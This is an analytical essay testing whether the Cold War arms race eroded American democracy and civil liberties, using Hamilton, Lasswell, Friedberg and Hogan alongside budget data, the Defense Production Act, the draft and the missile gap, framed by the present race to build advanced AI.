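# Do long arms races weaken democracy and civil liberties? The Cold War record and the race to build advanced AI

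## The argument and how it can be tested

In an arms race, two or more rivals build up military strength over years, each in response to the other, without necessarily fighting. To stay in the race, a state has to mobilise, which means putting money, people, industry and science into military preparation, for as long as its rival does. Since the eighteenth century, politicians and scholars have argued that a free country cannot stay mobilised for decades and remain as free as it was. Most of them have feared democratic erosion rather than a coup. Democratic erosion is a lasting loss of electoral competition, of legislative and judicial checks, or of protected liberties.

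The United States between 1945 and 1991 is the obvious case for testing the argument. It was already a democracy when its contest with the Soviet Union began, and until then it had not had a strong central state of the European kind. During the contest it built a permanent apparatus of armed forces, intelligence agencies and classified information, which historians call the national security state. The old worry is relevant again now that states and firms are racing to build the most capable AI systems.

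### From Hamilton to Lasswell

Alexander Hamilton set out an early and fairly complete version of the argument in *The Federalist 8*, written in November 1787 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the federal constitution. The essay considers what would happen if the American states split into rival confederacies. Hamilton reasoned that the weaker ones would turn first to professional armies and fortifications to make up for their small numbers. To run these they would need a stronger executive, since war by its nature increases executive power at the expense of the legislature. The stronger confederacies would then start losing to their smaller neighbours and would soon copy them. Each state responds sensibly to the last one's move and none intends to create a despotism, but people who live under constant alarm become "willing to run the risk of being less free".

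Hamilton also said where the argument should fail. He thought Britain had kept its liberty because it was an island with a strong navy and needed only a small army at home, and that on the continent it would have fallen under the absolute power of one man. Much of the damage in his account comes from large armies in a country that expects invasion. Civilians there suffer repeated infringements of their rights, grow used to them, and come to see the soldiers first as protectors and then as superiors. In the Cold War, bombers and missiles exposed America to attack but did not make an invasion likely, so by Hamilton's reasoning a missile race might leave much of civil life unaffected.

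James Madison made a broader claim in 1795, when he warned that war carries the seed of every other enemy of liberty and that no nation stays free through continual warfare. *How Has War Shaped American Democracy?*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, takes up his warning and extends the question to preparation for war. This goes beyond Madison's claim, which was about fighting.

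*Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* (The National Interest, 2021) recounts how both sides of the American debate over intervention abroad used the argument in the twentieth century. Opponents said that joining Europe's wars would regiment American society. Woodrow Wilson said in St. Louis in 1919 that staying out of the League of Nations would do so, because a United States on its own would need a great standing army and could not be a free nation under military orders. Franklin Roosevelt's allies said much the same about a world run by Germany and Japan. NSC-68, the 1950 paper that set out the Truman administration's strategy towards the Soviet Union, made a similar argument. Bell (1949), a Trotskyist writer, reported that the Committee for Economic Development, a body of senior businessmen, had also warned that undue secrecy in defence policy could lead to a "garrison-police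 state".

The phrase echoes the American political scientist Harold Lasswell, whose *The Garrison State* (1941) described a society in which "specialists on violence" are the most powerful group. He offered this as one possible future, to which a careful reader should assign a probability, and he denied that it was inevitable.

His sequence starts with fear. Because aircraft can kill civilians far behind the front, danger spreads to the whole population and the nation becomes a single technical enterprise for fighting. Power then passes from businessmen, who are skilled at bargaining, to soldiers who have learned to manage factories, personnel and public relations, because fighting strength in a modern economy depends on all three. The rulers must also maintain morale, since a few disaffected workers can wreck an assembly line. To do so, they use propaganda, impose a universal duty to work,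 with forced labour for the unskilled and the politically suspect, and narrow the gap in incomes somewhat.

The rulers then replace elections with plebiscites, which allow only a show of unanimity, and suppress rival parties. If they permit a large assembly at all, it meets for a short time each year to ratify their decisions. They use war scares to keep the public willing to forgo consumer goods. Lasswell thought that once the scares lost their effect, the rulers would feel the need for some actual bloodshed.

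This did not literally happen in the United States. Americans held contested elections throughout the Cold War, and Congress kept sitting. In 1962 Lasswell revised the idea to describe dominance by the military and the police together, and he allowed that the outward forms of democracy might survive it. The later version is more plausible but much harder to refute, because a contested election no longer counts against it. Lasswell's 1941 distinction between "authority", the power that people formally expect an office to have, and "control", the power it actually has, partly solves this problem. A parliament with authority but no control is only ceremonial, so the test for each institution is whether it could still change an outcome that the security officials wanted.

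### The chain

Hamilton and Lasswell differ over a good deal, but a common argument lies under both, and it has four links.

1. A long arms race needs resources on a scale that an ordinary peacetime state does not take. This is wrong if a country can keep pace for decades on a modest or shrinking share of its output, for instance because one kind of weapon does the work of a mass army.
2. Getting the resources needs compulsion and discretion. Compulsion means heavy taxes, conscription and orders to industry. Discretion means that officials act without asking the legislature beforehand or telling the public afterwards. This is wrong if the state can buy most of what it needs, with money that the legislature votes in the usual way, from firms and workers who are free to refuse.
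3. Compulsion and discretion weaken checks and rights. This is wrong if legislators go on cutting and refusing, judges go on ruling against the executive and getting their way, and people who oppose the build-up can say so without punishment.
4. The losses outlast the threat. This is wrong if the powers lapse when the danger does. There is an intermediate outcome, the ratchet, in which powers taken in a crisis shrink afterwards but not to their earlier level. A ratchet would be enough to keep the argument alive, since a race that lasts for decades will contain several crises and the remainders would add up.

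The fourth link is hard to test because the threat does not go away while an arms race continues. The only evidence comes from lulls, such as the thaw of the 1970s, and from the years after 1991.

Fear can also bypass the first two links and damage rights directly, whether or not the state needs anything from the people it harms. A government that dismisses a clerk for his opinions, for example, gains no weapons by doing so. Neta Crawford, a scholar of international relations, argues that fear, and the mobilisation that amplifies it, can wear away the trust, tolerance and civil discourse on which democracy depends, even in peacetime. If she is right, evidence that an arms race was cheap, or that the public consented to fund it, would rule out only one of the ways it could harm democracy.

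There is some cross-national evidence on the third link. *External Threat and Democratic Institutions* compares 49 democracies between 1989 and 2004 and reports that a high level of external threat made parliaments significantly less likely to have the power to veto military missions, but did not necessarily lower the quality of democratic competition in general. The harm may therefore be real but limited to security policy, where a judgment about democracy as a whole would miss it. The result does not support much more than that, because a sample of democracies is poorly suited to detecting countries that had already ceased to be democracies under threat, and almost all of the years fall after the Cold War.

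### Rules for the test

Four questions help assess whether democracy and civil liberties have eroded. Can the party in power still lose an election, including to someone who attacked its defence policy? Can the legislature see what it is paying for, refuse it, and take back powers it has lent? Do courts hear security cases against the executive, and does the executive obey when it loses? How many people lost their work or their freedom over their opinions and associations? Large budgets, large armies and long lists of contractors are measures of mobilisation, and counting them as erosion would assume the conclusion.

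To count as erosion, the loss also has to last. Lasswell left out the powers that governments take in wartime emergencies, because they lack permanence and public acceptance. An injustice that the courts put right after six years is still a harm and belongs in the record, but it is weak evidence of erosion. The record should also include gains. Kier and Krebs (2012), in their *Introduction* to a comparative volume on war and democracy, describe the effects of war on liberal institutions as diverse and often contradictory. They write that fear of the Soviet Union helped create the national security state, but that the demands of mobilising for war have also helped parliaments advance.

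The Graduate Institute's *Garrison State Project*, which ran in Geneva from 2015 to 2019, set out to test Lasswell's idea on seven democracies over almost 70 years. It used a milder definition than his, in which security organisations grow, do more, and face less and less oversight. David Sylvan, who led the project, found the garrison state very hard to measure. Officials deliberately leave much of the relevant activity undocumented or classify the records, and most governments hide intelligence spending among other budget lines. A thin public record may therefore mean either that little happened or that the activity was kept secret.

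Friedberg (2000), in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, compares the Cold War United States with "paths not taken", meaning policies that had serious support at the time and a real chance of adoption. The main alternatives would all have required a more intrusive state, so he judges the actual outcome restrained. He also grants that the American state was bigger and stronger in 1950 than in 1930. Both can be true. Comparing the outcome with the harsher programmes that officials considered shows how well American institutions resisted the pressure. To learn whether the race did harm, one has to compare the country with what it would have been without the race, because a democracy could reject the harsher programmes and still be harmed.

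Wilson and the drafters of NSC-68 made a further comparison, with a United States that had declined to compete and faced a hostile Eurasia alone. The National Interest defends the interventionist presidents on the ground that they accepted that some decades of Cold War would warp civil liberty, but expected permanent isolation to warp it more. They may have been right, but nobody can observe what would have happened in an isolated America, and a defence that rests on it can be used to excuse almost any measure.

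The last difficulty is that the United States was in an arms race, shooting wars and an ideological conflict during the same years, and each of these can damage civil liberties without the others. It fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and sent large ground forces to Vietnam from 1965. War casualties provoke dissent that governments are tempted to silence. In the ideological conflict, communism had American adherents, so officials could treat a citizen's opinions as a sign of loyalty to the enemy. President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees in March 1947, more than two years before the first Soviet atomic test. It is hard to blame that order on a nuclear arms race, because only the United States had atomic weapons at the time.

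Timing helps separate the effects of the arms race from those of war. From the Korean armistice in 1953 until 1965, and again from 1973 to 1991, the United States armed against the Soviet Union without fighting a war on the scale of Korea or Vietnam. A restriction that began or grew in those years is stronger evidence of the arms race's influence than one that began during the fighting. A restriction's purpose also helps, since a rule protecting warhead designs is more closely tied to the arms race than a rule against communist union officials. The effects of war and the arms race still can't be fully separated. Truman's advisers argued for rearmament in April 1950, but military spending rose sharply only after North Korea invaded the South that June.

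The question is old, but scholars have done less of this sorting than one might expect. *In the Shadow of War* (2009) reported that few empirical political scientists had yet studied how international conflict affects liberal democracy, and that the long-run effects were especially underexplored.

### The Cold War race, 1949–1991

- 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb in August, ending a monopoly that the United States had held since 1945.
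- 1950: NSC-68 calls for a rapid build-up in April. The Korean War begins in June.
- 1952–53: The United States tests a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tests a thermonuclear device in August 1953, weeks after the Korean armistice.
- 1957: The Soviet Union tests an intercontinental missile and launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans conclude that their country has fallen behind.
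- 1961: President Eisenhower, on leaving office, warns of the influence of a "military-industrial complex".
- 1962: Soviet missiles in Cuba bring the two countries close to nuclear war.
- 1963: The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agree to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.
- 1965–73: American ground troops fight in Vietnam. The Soviet Union catches up in numbers of long-range missiles.
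- 1972: The two governments sign their first agreements to limit strategic arms, at the height of the thaw known as détente.
- 1979: Soviet troops enter Afghanistan in December, and détente collapses.
- 1981–86: American military spending climbs steeply under President Reagan.
- 1987: Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agree to scrap their land-based missiles of intermediate range.
- 1991: The two countries sign a treaty in July to cut their long-range nuclear forces. The Soviet Union dissolves in December.

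## Taxes, industry and conscription in the Cold War United States

Until the Cold War, the United States mobilised for each major war and disbanded most of its forces afterwards. In the last of these cycles, defence spending rose from 1.7 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in fiscal 1940 to 37 per cent in 1944, then fell to 3.5 per cent in 1948, according to historical budget tables from the White House (2020). If the first link in the chain holds, a country in a long arms race can no longer demobilise in this way. It needs a standing war economy, in which the state directs a large share of output to arms through taxes, orders, price controls or ownership. Between 1950 and 1953 the United States moved substantially towards such an economy. It then dismantled much of it, although the arms race continued for almost forty more years.

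### What NSC-68 asked for

In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. The resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68*, reached him in April. Its main author was Paul Nitze, the head of policy planning at the State Department. *NSC 68* predicted that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack. It called for much stronger land, sea and air forces, more atomic weapons and better civil defence to deter such an attack or survive it. It also called for the build-up to continue for as long as it took to change Soviet behaviour.

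NSC 68 argued that the United States could easily afford the build-up. By its figures, the country was spending 6 to 7 per cent of its national product on the military, compared with 13.8 per cent in the Soviet Union, and in an emergency the American share for arms and foreign aid could rise above 50 per cent. About 4.75 million Americans were out of work in March 1950, so the economy had unused capacity. If it grew as hoped, the government could pay for the build-up out of that growth without lowering living standards. The paper's conclusions were less optimistic, describing the build-up as costly and likely to involve "significant domestic financial and economic adjustments".

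The same paper puts American national output at $250 billion and planned Soviet output at $65 billion. On those numbers, the United States was already spending roughly $16 billion a year on defence and the Soviet Union $9 billion. The comparison overstates the American effort, because a dollar bought far more soldiers in Russia, and the drafters believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in important kinds of military strength. Still, it shows that a country with nearly four times its rival's output can keep up while spending a much smaller share of it on defence.

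NSC-68 proposed higher taxes and cuts in other programmes to pay for its plans, but gave no cost estimates. This fitted badly with the politics of the time (Nitze and Drew 1994). The secretary of defence was holding the military budget to $13.5 billion, and Truman had earlier favoured between $5 billion and $7 billion. In April Truman declined to endorse the paper and sent it back, asking for the likely costs. Then North Korea invaded the South. In December Truman approved a four-year build-up and declared a national emergency two days later. The defence budget for fiscal 1951 eventually reached $48.2 billion. Because turning such a budget into weapons takes years, spending did not peak until fiscal 1953, at $52.8 billion.

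Congress voted this money in the ordinary way, which counts against the idea that an arms race forces a government to act without consent. The public's consent, however, was less well informed. NSC-68 stated that the people must have enough information to form an intelligent opinion, but it remained classified until 1975. According to Nitze and Drew, officials planned to have prominent citizens restate its themes in short "Hemingway sentences" for speeches and press releases.

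### A falling share of a growing economy

The figures below come from the White House tables. Fiscal 1950 ended five days after the invasion of South Korea, so it is a fair measure of the burden before the war. The last column covers education, health, pensions, income support and veterans' benefits.

| Fiscal year | Defence, % of GDP | Defence, % of federal spending | Social programmes, % of GDP |
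|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 37.0 | 86.7 | 0.9 |
| 1950 | 4.9 | 32.2 | 5.1 |
| 1953 | 13.8 | 69.4 | 3.1 |
| 1960 | 9.0 | 52.2 | 4.9 |
| 1965 | 7.1 | 42.8 | 5.2 |
| 1968 | 9.1 | 46.0 | 6.6 |
| 1979 | 4.5 | 23.1 | 10.4 |
| 1986 | 6.0 | 27.6 | 10.6 |

At its Korean War peak, defence spending's share of the US economy was a little over a third of what it had been in 1944. By 1979 that share had fallen by another two thirds, though the United States was still in the arms race. Defence spending more than doubled in dollars between 1953 and 1979, but its share fell because prices rose and the economy grew. From 1971 the federal government spent more on social programmes than on defence.

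This is strong evidence against the first link in its simple form, in which the effort has to stay at wartime levels or keep rising. The race was still expensive. In 1958, with no war on, defence took 9.9 per cent of GDP, more than at the height of the fighting in Vietnam ten years later. That spending came from the arms race and the alliances that went with it. Even at its low point in 1979, the share was more than two and a half times that of 1940. Americans therefore paid much more for defence than they had been used to in peacetime, though much less than they would have in a war economy.

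Defence spending as a share of GDP also does not show how the state raised the money. For the Korean War, Congress raised income taxes and put a special tax on excess profits. The profits tax expired at the end of 1953, but the top rate of income tax stayed at 91 per cent until 1964, although few people earned enough to pay it. The Reagan administration paid for much of its build-up in the 1980s by borrowing from lenders who, unlike taxpayers, chose to provide the money. After a large tax cut in 1981, defence spending rose from 4.5 to 6.0 per cent of GDP, social programmes kept their share, and interest on the federal debt rose from 1.7 per cent of GDP in 1979 to 3.0 per cent in 1986.

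### The Defense Production Act

In September 1950 Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which gave Truman legal powers to run a war economy. The act was modeled on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942 and had seven parts, called titles. *Statement of Luke A. Nicastro* (Nicastro, 2024), testimony to a House subcommittee by an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, describes what happened to each title.

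| Title | Power | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| I | Make firms put defence orders first; allocate materials and facilities | Survives |
| II | Requisition property | Lapsed 30 June 1953 |
| III | Lend to firms, guarantee loans and promise purchases, to expand capacity | Survives |
| IV | Set ceilings on prices and wages | Lapsed 30 April 1953 |
| V | Settle labour disputes | Lapsed 30 April 1953 |
| VI | Control consumer and property credit | Lapsed 30 June 1953 |
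| VII | General provisions, including voluntary agreements with industry and the power to collect information from firms | Survives |

Title IV also covered the rationing of consumer goods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Together, the four titles that lapsed would have let a president run much of the civilian economy. Congress let them lapse before the Korean armistice of July 1953 and did not revive them for Sputnik, Cuba, Vietnam or Afghanistan. President Nixon froze wages and prices in 1971, but under a separate law and to fight inflation. When Truman tried to go beyond the act by seizing the steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against him.

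The surviving powers of the Defense Production Act are milder, but some can still compel firms. Under Title I, a firm that can fill a defence order must accept it and give it priority over other orders. The Defense Department places about 300,000 such orders a year, and it pays for them. It says it has not used the power to allocate materials since 1974, although the same clause underlies a standing scheme for using civilian airliners in an emergency. Title III, the main federal tool for building up defence industry, offers firms incentives. Nicastro reports that presidents seem not to have used it at all between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s, roughly fifteen years of the arms race.

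The powers in the surviving titles of the Defense Production Act do seem to have ratcheted up. In 1950 the act defined national defence as the work of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and related agencies, along with military aid to allies. Congress later widened the definition to include energy production, space, emergency preparedness, critical infrastructure and homeland security. Powers granted for the Korean War are still in force after the end of the Soviet Union, and presidents have used them for purposes that have little to do with any rival, such as the supply of vaccines and baby formula.

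The Defense Production Act has left the government with only a small lasting increase in power. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done dozens of times. The Congressional Research Service notes that a few provisions are exempt. The act mostly compels suppliers, who have to make their other customers wait. It's hard to see how it could be used to sway an election or silence a critic.

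### Universal training and the draft

Conscription was a much heavier form of compulsion. In October 1945 Truman asked Congress to require a year of military training from every young man, to build a reserve for emergencies. He kept asking for years, with the support of General George Marshall and most of the army's leadership. Churches, pacifists, colleges, farm organisations and much of the labour movement opposed him. So did conservative Republicans around Senator Robert Taft, who saw peacetime compulsory training as a step towards becoming like the militarised states America had just fought. Air power helped the opponents' case, since bombers seemed to offer a defence without a mass army.

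Congress chose the draft over universal military training. The wartime draft law had expired in 1947, and in June 1948, after the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and as relations over Berlin worsened, Congress passed a new one that left out universal training. In 1951, during the Korean War, it accepted universal training in principle. But the next year the House sent the bill to implement it back to committee, and the program never began.

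The difference mattered because the draft took only as many men as the forces needed, which in some years around 1960 was fewer than 100,000. But Congress kept renewing the draft law in peacetime, and the army drafted well over a million men between the Korean armistice and the arrival of ground troops in Vietnam. Those men lost up to two years of their freedom to the arms race, and a man who refused could go to prison. By the timing test, this is the clearest case of the arms race itself compelling ordinary citizens without a large war.

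The draft also affected men who were never drafted. Students could get deferments, as could workers in occupations the government valued. A 1965 Selective Service memorandum called the use of this pressure to steer young men into useful careers "channeling". In October 1967 the system's director, General Lewis Hershey, encouraged local boards to reclassify men who obstructed the draft or military recruitment, which would end their deferments. This is an example of the third link, because a power granted to raise troops had become a way to punish protest. The Supreme Court checked this in 1970, when it ruled that the boards had no authority to speed up a man's induction as a penalty, but by then some men had already been punished for their opinions.

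The government's authority to draft men lapsed in mid-1973, eighteen years before the Soviet Union collapsed and at a time when it had caught up with the United States in numbers of long-range missiles. The Vietnam War had made the draft hated, and Richard Nixon had campaigned on ending it. The same anger helped to win eighteen-year-olds the vote. President Carter brought back registration in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but nobody has been called up under it. The all-volunteer force also proved affordable. According to White House figures, military personnel costs fell from 39 per cent of defence spending in 1973 to 31 per cent in 1980, partly because the forces shrank. The end of the draft is evidence against the fourth link, the claim that powers of this kind outlast the danger.

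### Eisenhower's cheaper strategy

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and expected the contest to last for decades. He worried that a country could lose it by wrecking its own economy, and that permanent high spending would bring permanent controls. The New Look, the strategy he approved that October, relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter attacks that the United States would otherwise have needed large armies to meet. The army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to under 900,000 in 1960, while the nuclear stockpile grew from roughly a thousand weapons to more than 18,000. Defence spending fell from $52.8 billion in fiscal 1953 to $42.5 billion in 1956.

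Nuclear warheads were cheap. In 1962, the first year for which the White House tables give the detail, the atomic part of the defence budget was $2.1 billion out of $52.3 billion. The bombers, missiles and submarines that carried the warheads cost far more, but a strategy that relied on nuclear weapons still needed fewer soldiers than the alternatives. President Kennedy thought this strategy too rigid and rebuilt some of the conventional forces, but defence still took a smaller share of GDP in 1965 than when he took office.

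Eisenhower's choice to rely on nuclear retaliation is the exception that the first link allows for, in which one kind of weapon substitutes for a mass army. It eased the pressure on taxpayers and conscripts but increased the pressure towards presidential discretion and secrecy, which budget figures do not show. A strategy of rapid nuclear retaliation leaves the decision to one person, with very little time, and gives the government many secrets to keep.

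### Friedberg's explanation

In a 1992 article, Friedberg asked why the United States did not become a garrison state, and he answered at length in his 2000 book. He examines the mechanisms that turned the country's resources into military strength, divides them into five parts, and asks why the United States did not adopt the more demanding option in each.

Once the Korean emergency had passed, resistance to taxes and deficits limited military spending, and planners had to fit their strategy within that limit. The United States adopted a selective draft instead of universal military training, and eventually replaced the draft with a volunteer force.

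In industry, the third part, some officials wanted the government to move factories away from cities that the Soviet Union might bomb, and to protect or subsidise the trades that a long war would need. The government mostly limited itself to advice, tax breaks and stockpiles of raw materials. The armed services had traditionally relied on their own arsenals and shipyards for many weapons, but during the Cold War they turned much more to private firms. Senator Harley Kilgore had proposed a central agency with broad powers to plan and direct the nation's science, but Congress created a much weaker National Science Foundation in 1950. The armed services paid for most military research through contracts with companies and universities.

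Friedberg's explanation has three elements: institutions, interests and ideas. The constitution divides power between president and Congress, so opponents of a stronger central state could block it by winning in just one of several places. Interest groups could defend themselves by calling a proposal "statist", a damaging charge during a contest with the Soviet Union. He also thinks that many senior officials sincerely believed in limiting their own power, which he finds unusual because national leaders elsewhere have tended to be keen to build up the state. But he acknowledges that many southern Democrats who wanted a weak government in Washington were protecting racial segregation, and he thinks that the most determined opponents of a strong state would have left America's allies dangerously exposed.

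The obvious rival explanation is that nuclear weapons let a weak government maintain the most formidable military force in the world, as the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued. Friedberg replies that the technology did not determine the choice. Several other policies were logical and had powerful supporters, and the Soviet Union, with the same weapons, built a vast army as well. He is right that nuclear weapons did not make a small state inevitable, but they and American wealth made a large one much easier to reject. Without the bomb, Eisenhower would have had to choose between a bigger army and a weaker defence of Europe, and it is far from certain that American distrust of the state would have kept the army small. This matters for any later arms race because the next decisive technology may not save money.

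Friedberg says he is not mainly concerned with the effects of mobilisation on domestic politics, law, education or culture. His evidence therefore bears on whether the race needed a war economy and how much compulsion it took. The claim in the book's abstract that the state did not "limit unduly" the political and personal freedom of its citizens concerns the third link, and a study of budgets, factories and the draft can't establish it.

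### Hogan's objection

Michael Hogan's *A Cross of Iron* (1998), which covers 1945 to 1954, reaches a gloomier conclusion. Its title comes from an April 1953 speech in which Eisenhower listed the schools and hospitals that could have been built for the price of a bomber. The Claremont Review of Books, which sides with Friedberg, quotes Hogan's summary of what Americans gave up. They "had to limit federal funding for housing, education, and other social investments" and live with military influence in civilian affairs, an increasingly imperial presidency, unwelcome taxes and persistent deficits.

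Hogan and Friedberg agree on more than this suggests. Hogan grants that the outcome could have been much worse, and he too describes a struggle between the builders of the national security state and people who feared a garrison state. Friedberg accepts that the state grew, and neither disputes that Congress rejected universal military training or that taxes were higher than before the war.

The budget record partly supports Hogan's claims about social spending. This spending fell from 5.1 to 3.1 per cent of GDP between 1950 and 1953, but more than 60 per cent of the 1950 figure was for veterans, whose benefits were declining anyway. Excluding veterans' benefits, social spending calculated from White House figures was about 1.9 per cent of GDP in both years. The Korean build-up seems to have frozen other social programmes rather than cut them. By 1986 the same programmes took about 10 per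 cent of GDP, so the arms race did not prevent a large welfare state in the long run. It may have delayed one, however, and programmes that arrived in 1965 came too late for people who needed housing in 1952.

The claim about persistent deficits is weaker, and it fits the 1980s much better than the early Cold War. The federal budget was in surplus in four of the eight fiscal years from 1947 to 1954, and interest on the debt fell from 1.7 per cent of GDP in 1950 to 1.2 per cent in 1954.

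Most of the remaining disagreement is over the standard of comparison, which new archival evidence would not settle. Friedberg compares the country with what it would have been under the universal training, industrial planning and higher taxes it rejected. Hogan compares it with what the same money and political attention could have achieved in a calmer world, the comparison that bears on whether the race did harm.

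Both comparisons depend on how much of the effort the race required, which nobody knows. The Claremont Review of Books suggests that more pressure on Moscow in the 1940s and 1950s might have ended the Cold War much earlier, in which case the restraint increased the total burden. Friedberg allows that Soviet leaders may have been less willing to take risks than American strategists feared, and that much smaller forces would have deterred them just as well. If so, part of the burden came from fear and misjudgment rather than from the needs of the race.

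### The Soviet burden

The Soviet Union did run a standing war economy. The state owned the factories, set prices, gave military plants first call on good materials and skilled workers, and conscripted young men throughout the Cold War. How much this cost is uncertain. The 13.8 per cent in NSC-68 was an early American estimate. In the early 1970s the Central Intelligence Agency put the burden at 6 to 8 per cent of national product. It raised the figure to between 11 and 13 per cent in 1976, after concluding that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than it had supposed, so that the same tanks and missiles used up more of the economy. By the mid-1980s its estimate was 15 to 17 per cent, and some critics, including Soviet economists who could at last speak openly, put it at 20 per cent or higher.

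For years the official Soviet defence budget was around 20 billion roubles. In 1989 Gorbachev announced that the real figure was about 77 billion. Prices set by planners were also a poor measure of real costs, so even the Soviet leadership may not have known what its forces cost.

By the agency's figures, the Soviet burden in the mid-1980s was at least two and a half times the American 6.0 per cent. Much of the gap comes from wealth, since a poorer country must give up more of its output to match a richer one's forces. The contrast does support Friedberg on one point. The two countries were in the same race, with the same kinds of weapons, but mobilised in very different ways, so the race did not by itself make a war economy necessary. The contrast is much weaker evidence of how mobilisation affects freedom. The Soviet Union had been a one-party dictatorship for decades before 1949, and it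 could devote so much of its output to arms because nobody could refuse.

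## Weapons contractors and Congress

Friedberg counts it as a success that the United States bought most of its weapons from private firms instead of making them in state arsenals. But contracting out also gave many people a stake in continuing the arms race. An armed service that proposes a new missile hopes to gain money and a larger role. The firm that wins the contract hires workers and chooses subcontractors in other districts, who hire more. A member of Congress whose voters would lose those jobs then has a reason to defend the missile whether or not the country needs it. None of this requires anyone to lie or conspire. If the pressure is strong enough, Congress keeps its legal power over the budget but stops using it, and elected bodies lose control of the size of the arms race.

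### Eisenhower's two warnings

President Eisenhower gave this problem its name, the "military-industrial complex", in a televised farewell address on 17 January 1961. In the National Archives' transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he says that the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War and now had a vast permanent one, and that another three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment. He warned against "the acquisition of unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought", by this complex, and added: "The potential for the disastrous rise of misplaced power exists and will persist."

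Eisenhower also called the arms industry an imperative need, and his proposed remedy was an alert and well-informed public. His own nuclear strategy had done much to build up the industry.

Eisenhower's second, less quoted warning was about science. He said research had become so expensive that "a government contract becomes virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity". He feared that federal money would come to dominate the nation's scholars and, conversely, that "public policy could itself become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". That night's news report, *Eisenhower cautions against 'Military-Industrial Complex' in farewell address* (Eaton, 1961), combined this warning and the first into one about a "military-scientific industrial elite".

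Herbert York, a physicist who had directed research at the Pentagon, later recalled asking Eisenhower whom he had in mind. Eisenhower named Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer, and Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb. Scientists like them won some arguments and lost others. Teller testified against the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, but the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. In 1978 the directors of the two main weapons laboratories urged President Carter not to agree to a complete test ban. He never concluded one, although the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan would probably have ended the talks anyway.

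### Mills and Melman

The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that the heads of the big corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch had become a single group. They came from similar backgrounds, moved between one another's institutions and settled the major questions of war and peace among themselves, leaving Congress to bargain over lesser matters. If he was right, elections should make little difference to major military decisions, and Congress should not be able to defeat anything the whole group wants. Congress's refusal of universal military training, which Truman and most of the army's leaders wanted, counts against this theory, though Mills could reply that business leaders had little stake in it.

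Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer, thought the government ran the weapons firms. In *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970), he described the Defense Department as the head office of an enormous company, with the contractors as its divisions. The department covered the contractors' costs, so they had little reason to save money, and its managers wanted to expand the enterprise they ran. If he was right, the military budget would grow whatever the enemy did, and civilian industry would decline as the military took its engineers and capital.

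The cancellation of a bomber is consistent with Melman's theory, since a head office may close one division and expand another. A deep and lasting fall in the whole budget would be much harder to reconcile with it. His forecast about civilian industry was partly right. American makers of steel and machine tools lost ground to competitors in West Germany and Japan, which spent less on arms, but military money also helped American firms lead the world in computers and aircraft.

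### The missile gap

The best-known example of the military-industrial complex at work is the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies judged that it could have 500 such missiles in service between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to internal papers in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). A force of that size might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. At the JFK Library panel *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled that analysts had earlier expected 500 Soviet bombers. When CIA economists showed that Soviet factories could not be building that many, the analysts forecast 500 missiles instead.

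In February 1960 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast of how many missile launchers the Soviet Union would have in service, and the Air Force dissented on the later years. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares the forecast and the dissent with the numbers that analysts later established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
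|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

In these years the United States always had at least as many intercontinental missiles in service as the Soviet Union, as Greg Thielmann, a former American diplomat, points out in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

The table only partly supports the view, often expressed, that the error was the fault of the Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers. For mid-1961, the year that caused most alarm, the Air Force figure lies inside the joint range, so agencies with no missiles to promote were also wrong by a factor of at least 35. The CIA papers attribute the error mainly to ignorance. Analysts could not watch most of Soviet territory, and they reasoned that failing to find launch sites did not prove there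 were none. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the error by boasting of missiles he did not have.

One expert panel's views are also hard to explain by self-interest. In August 1959 the CIA director consulted a panel that included men from Hughes Aircraft, Sylvania and the Air Force's missile division. Parkinson and Potter report that the panel had expected the Soviet Union to have made 30 to 40 test flights by then, but found that it had made 25. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace, which contradicted the earlier belief in a Soviet crash effort and weakened the case for an American one. Even so, it thought the Soviet Union could have as many as 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962.

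Self-interest explains more about how people used the estimates. The Air Force forecast diverged from the others for the later years, and Air Force officers leaked the highest figures to sympathetic journalists. Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap but could not say why without revealing secret flights over the Soviet Union. Some promoters of the Atlas missile proposed buying more Atlases to fill the gap, but Time's *Atlas at the Gap* reported that they had not yet persuaded Air Force commanders.

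The Democrats gained most. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign, despite receiving official briefings before the election, as Day points out in *Of myths and missiles*. The official forecasts were still far too high, so he was not simply inventing the gap. But Thielmann notes that he preferred the Air Force's numbers to what Eisenhower's officials told Congress.

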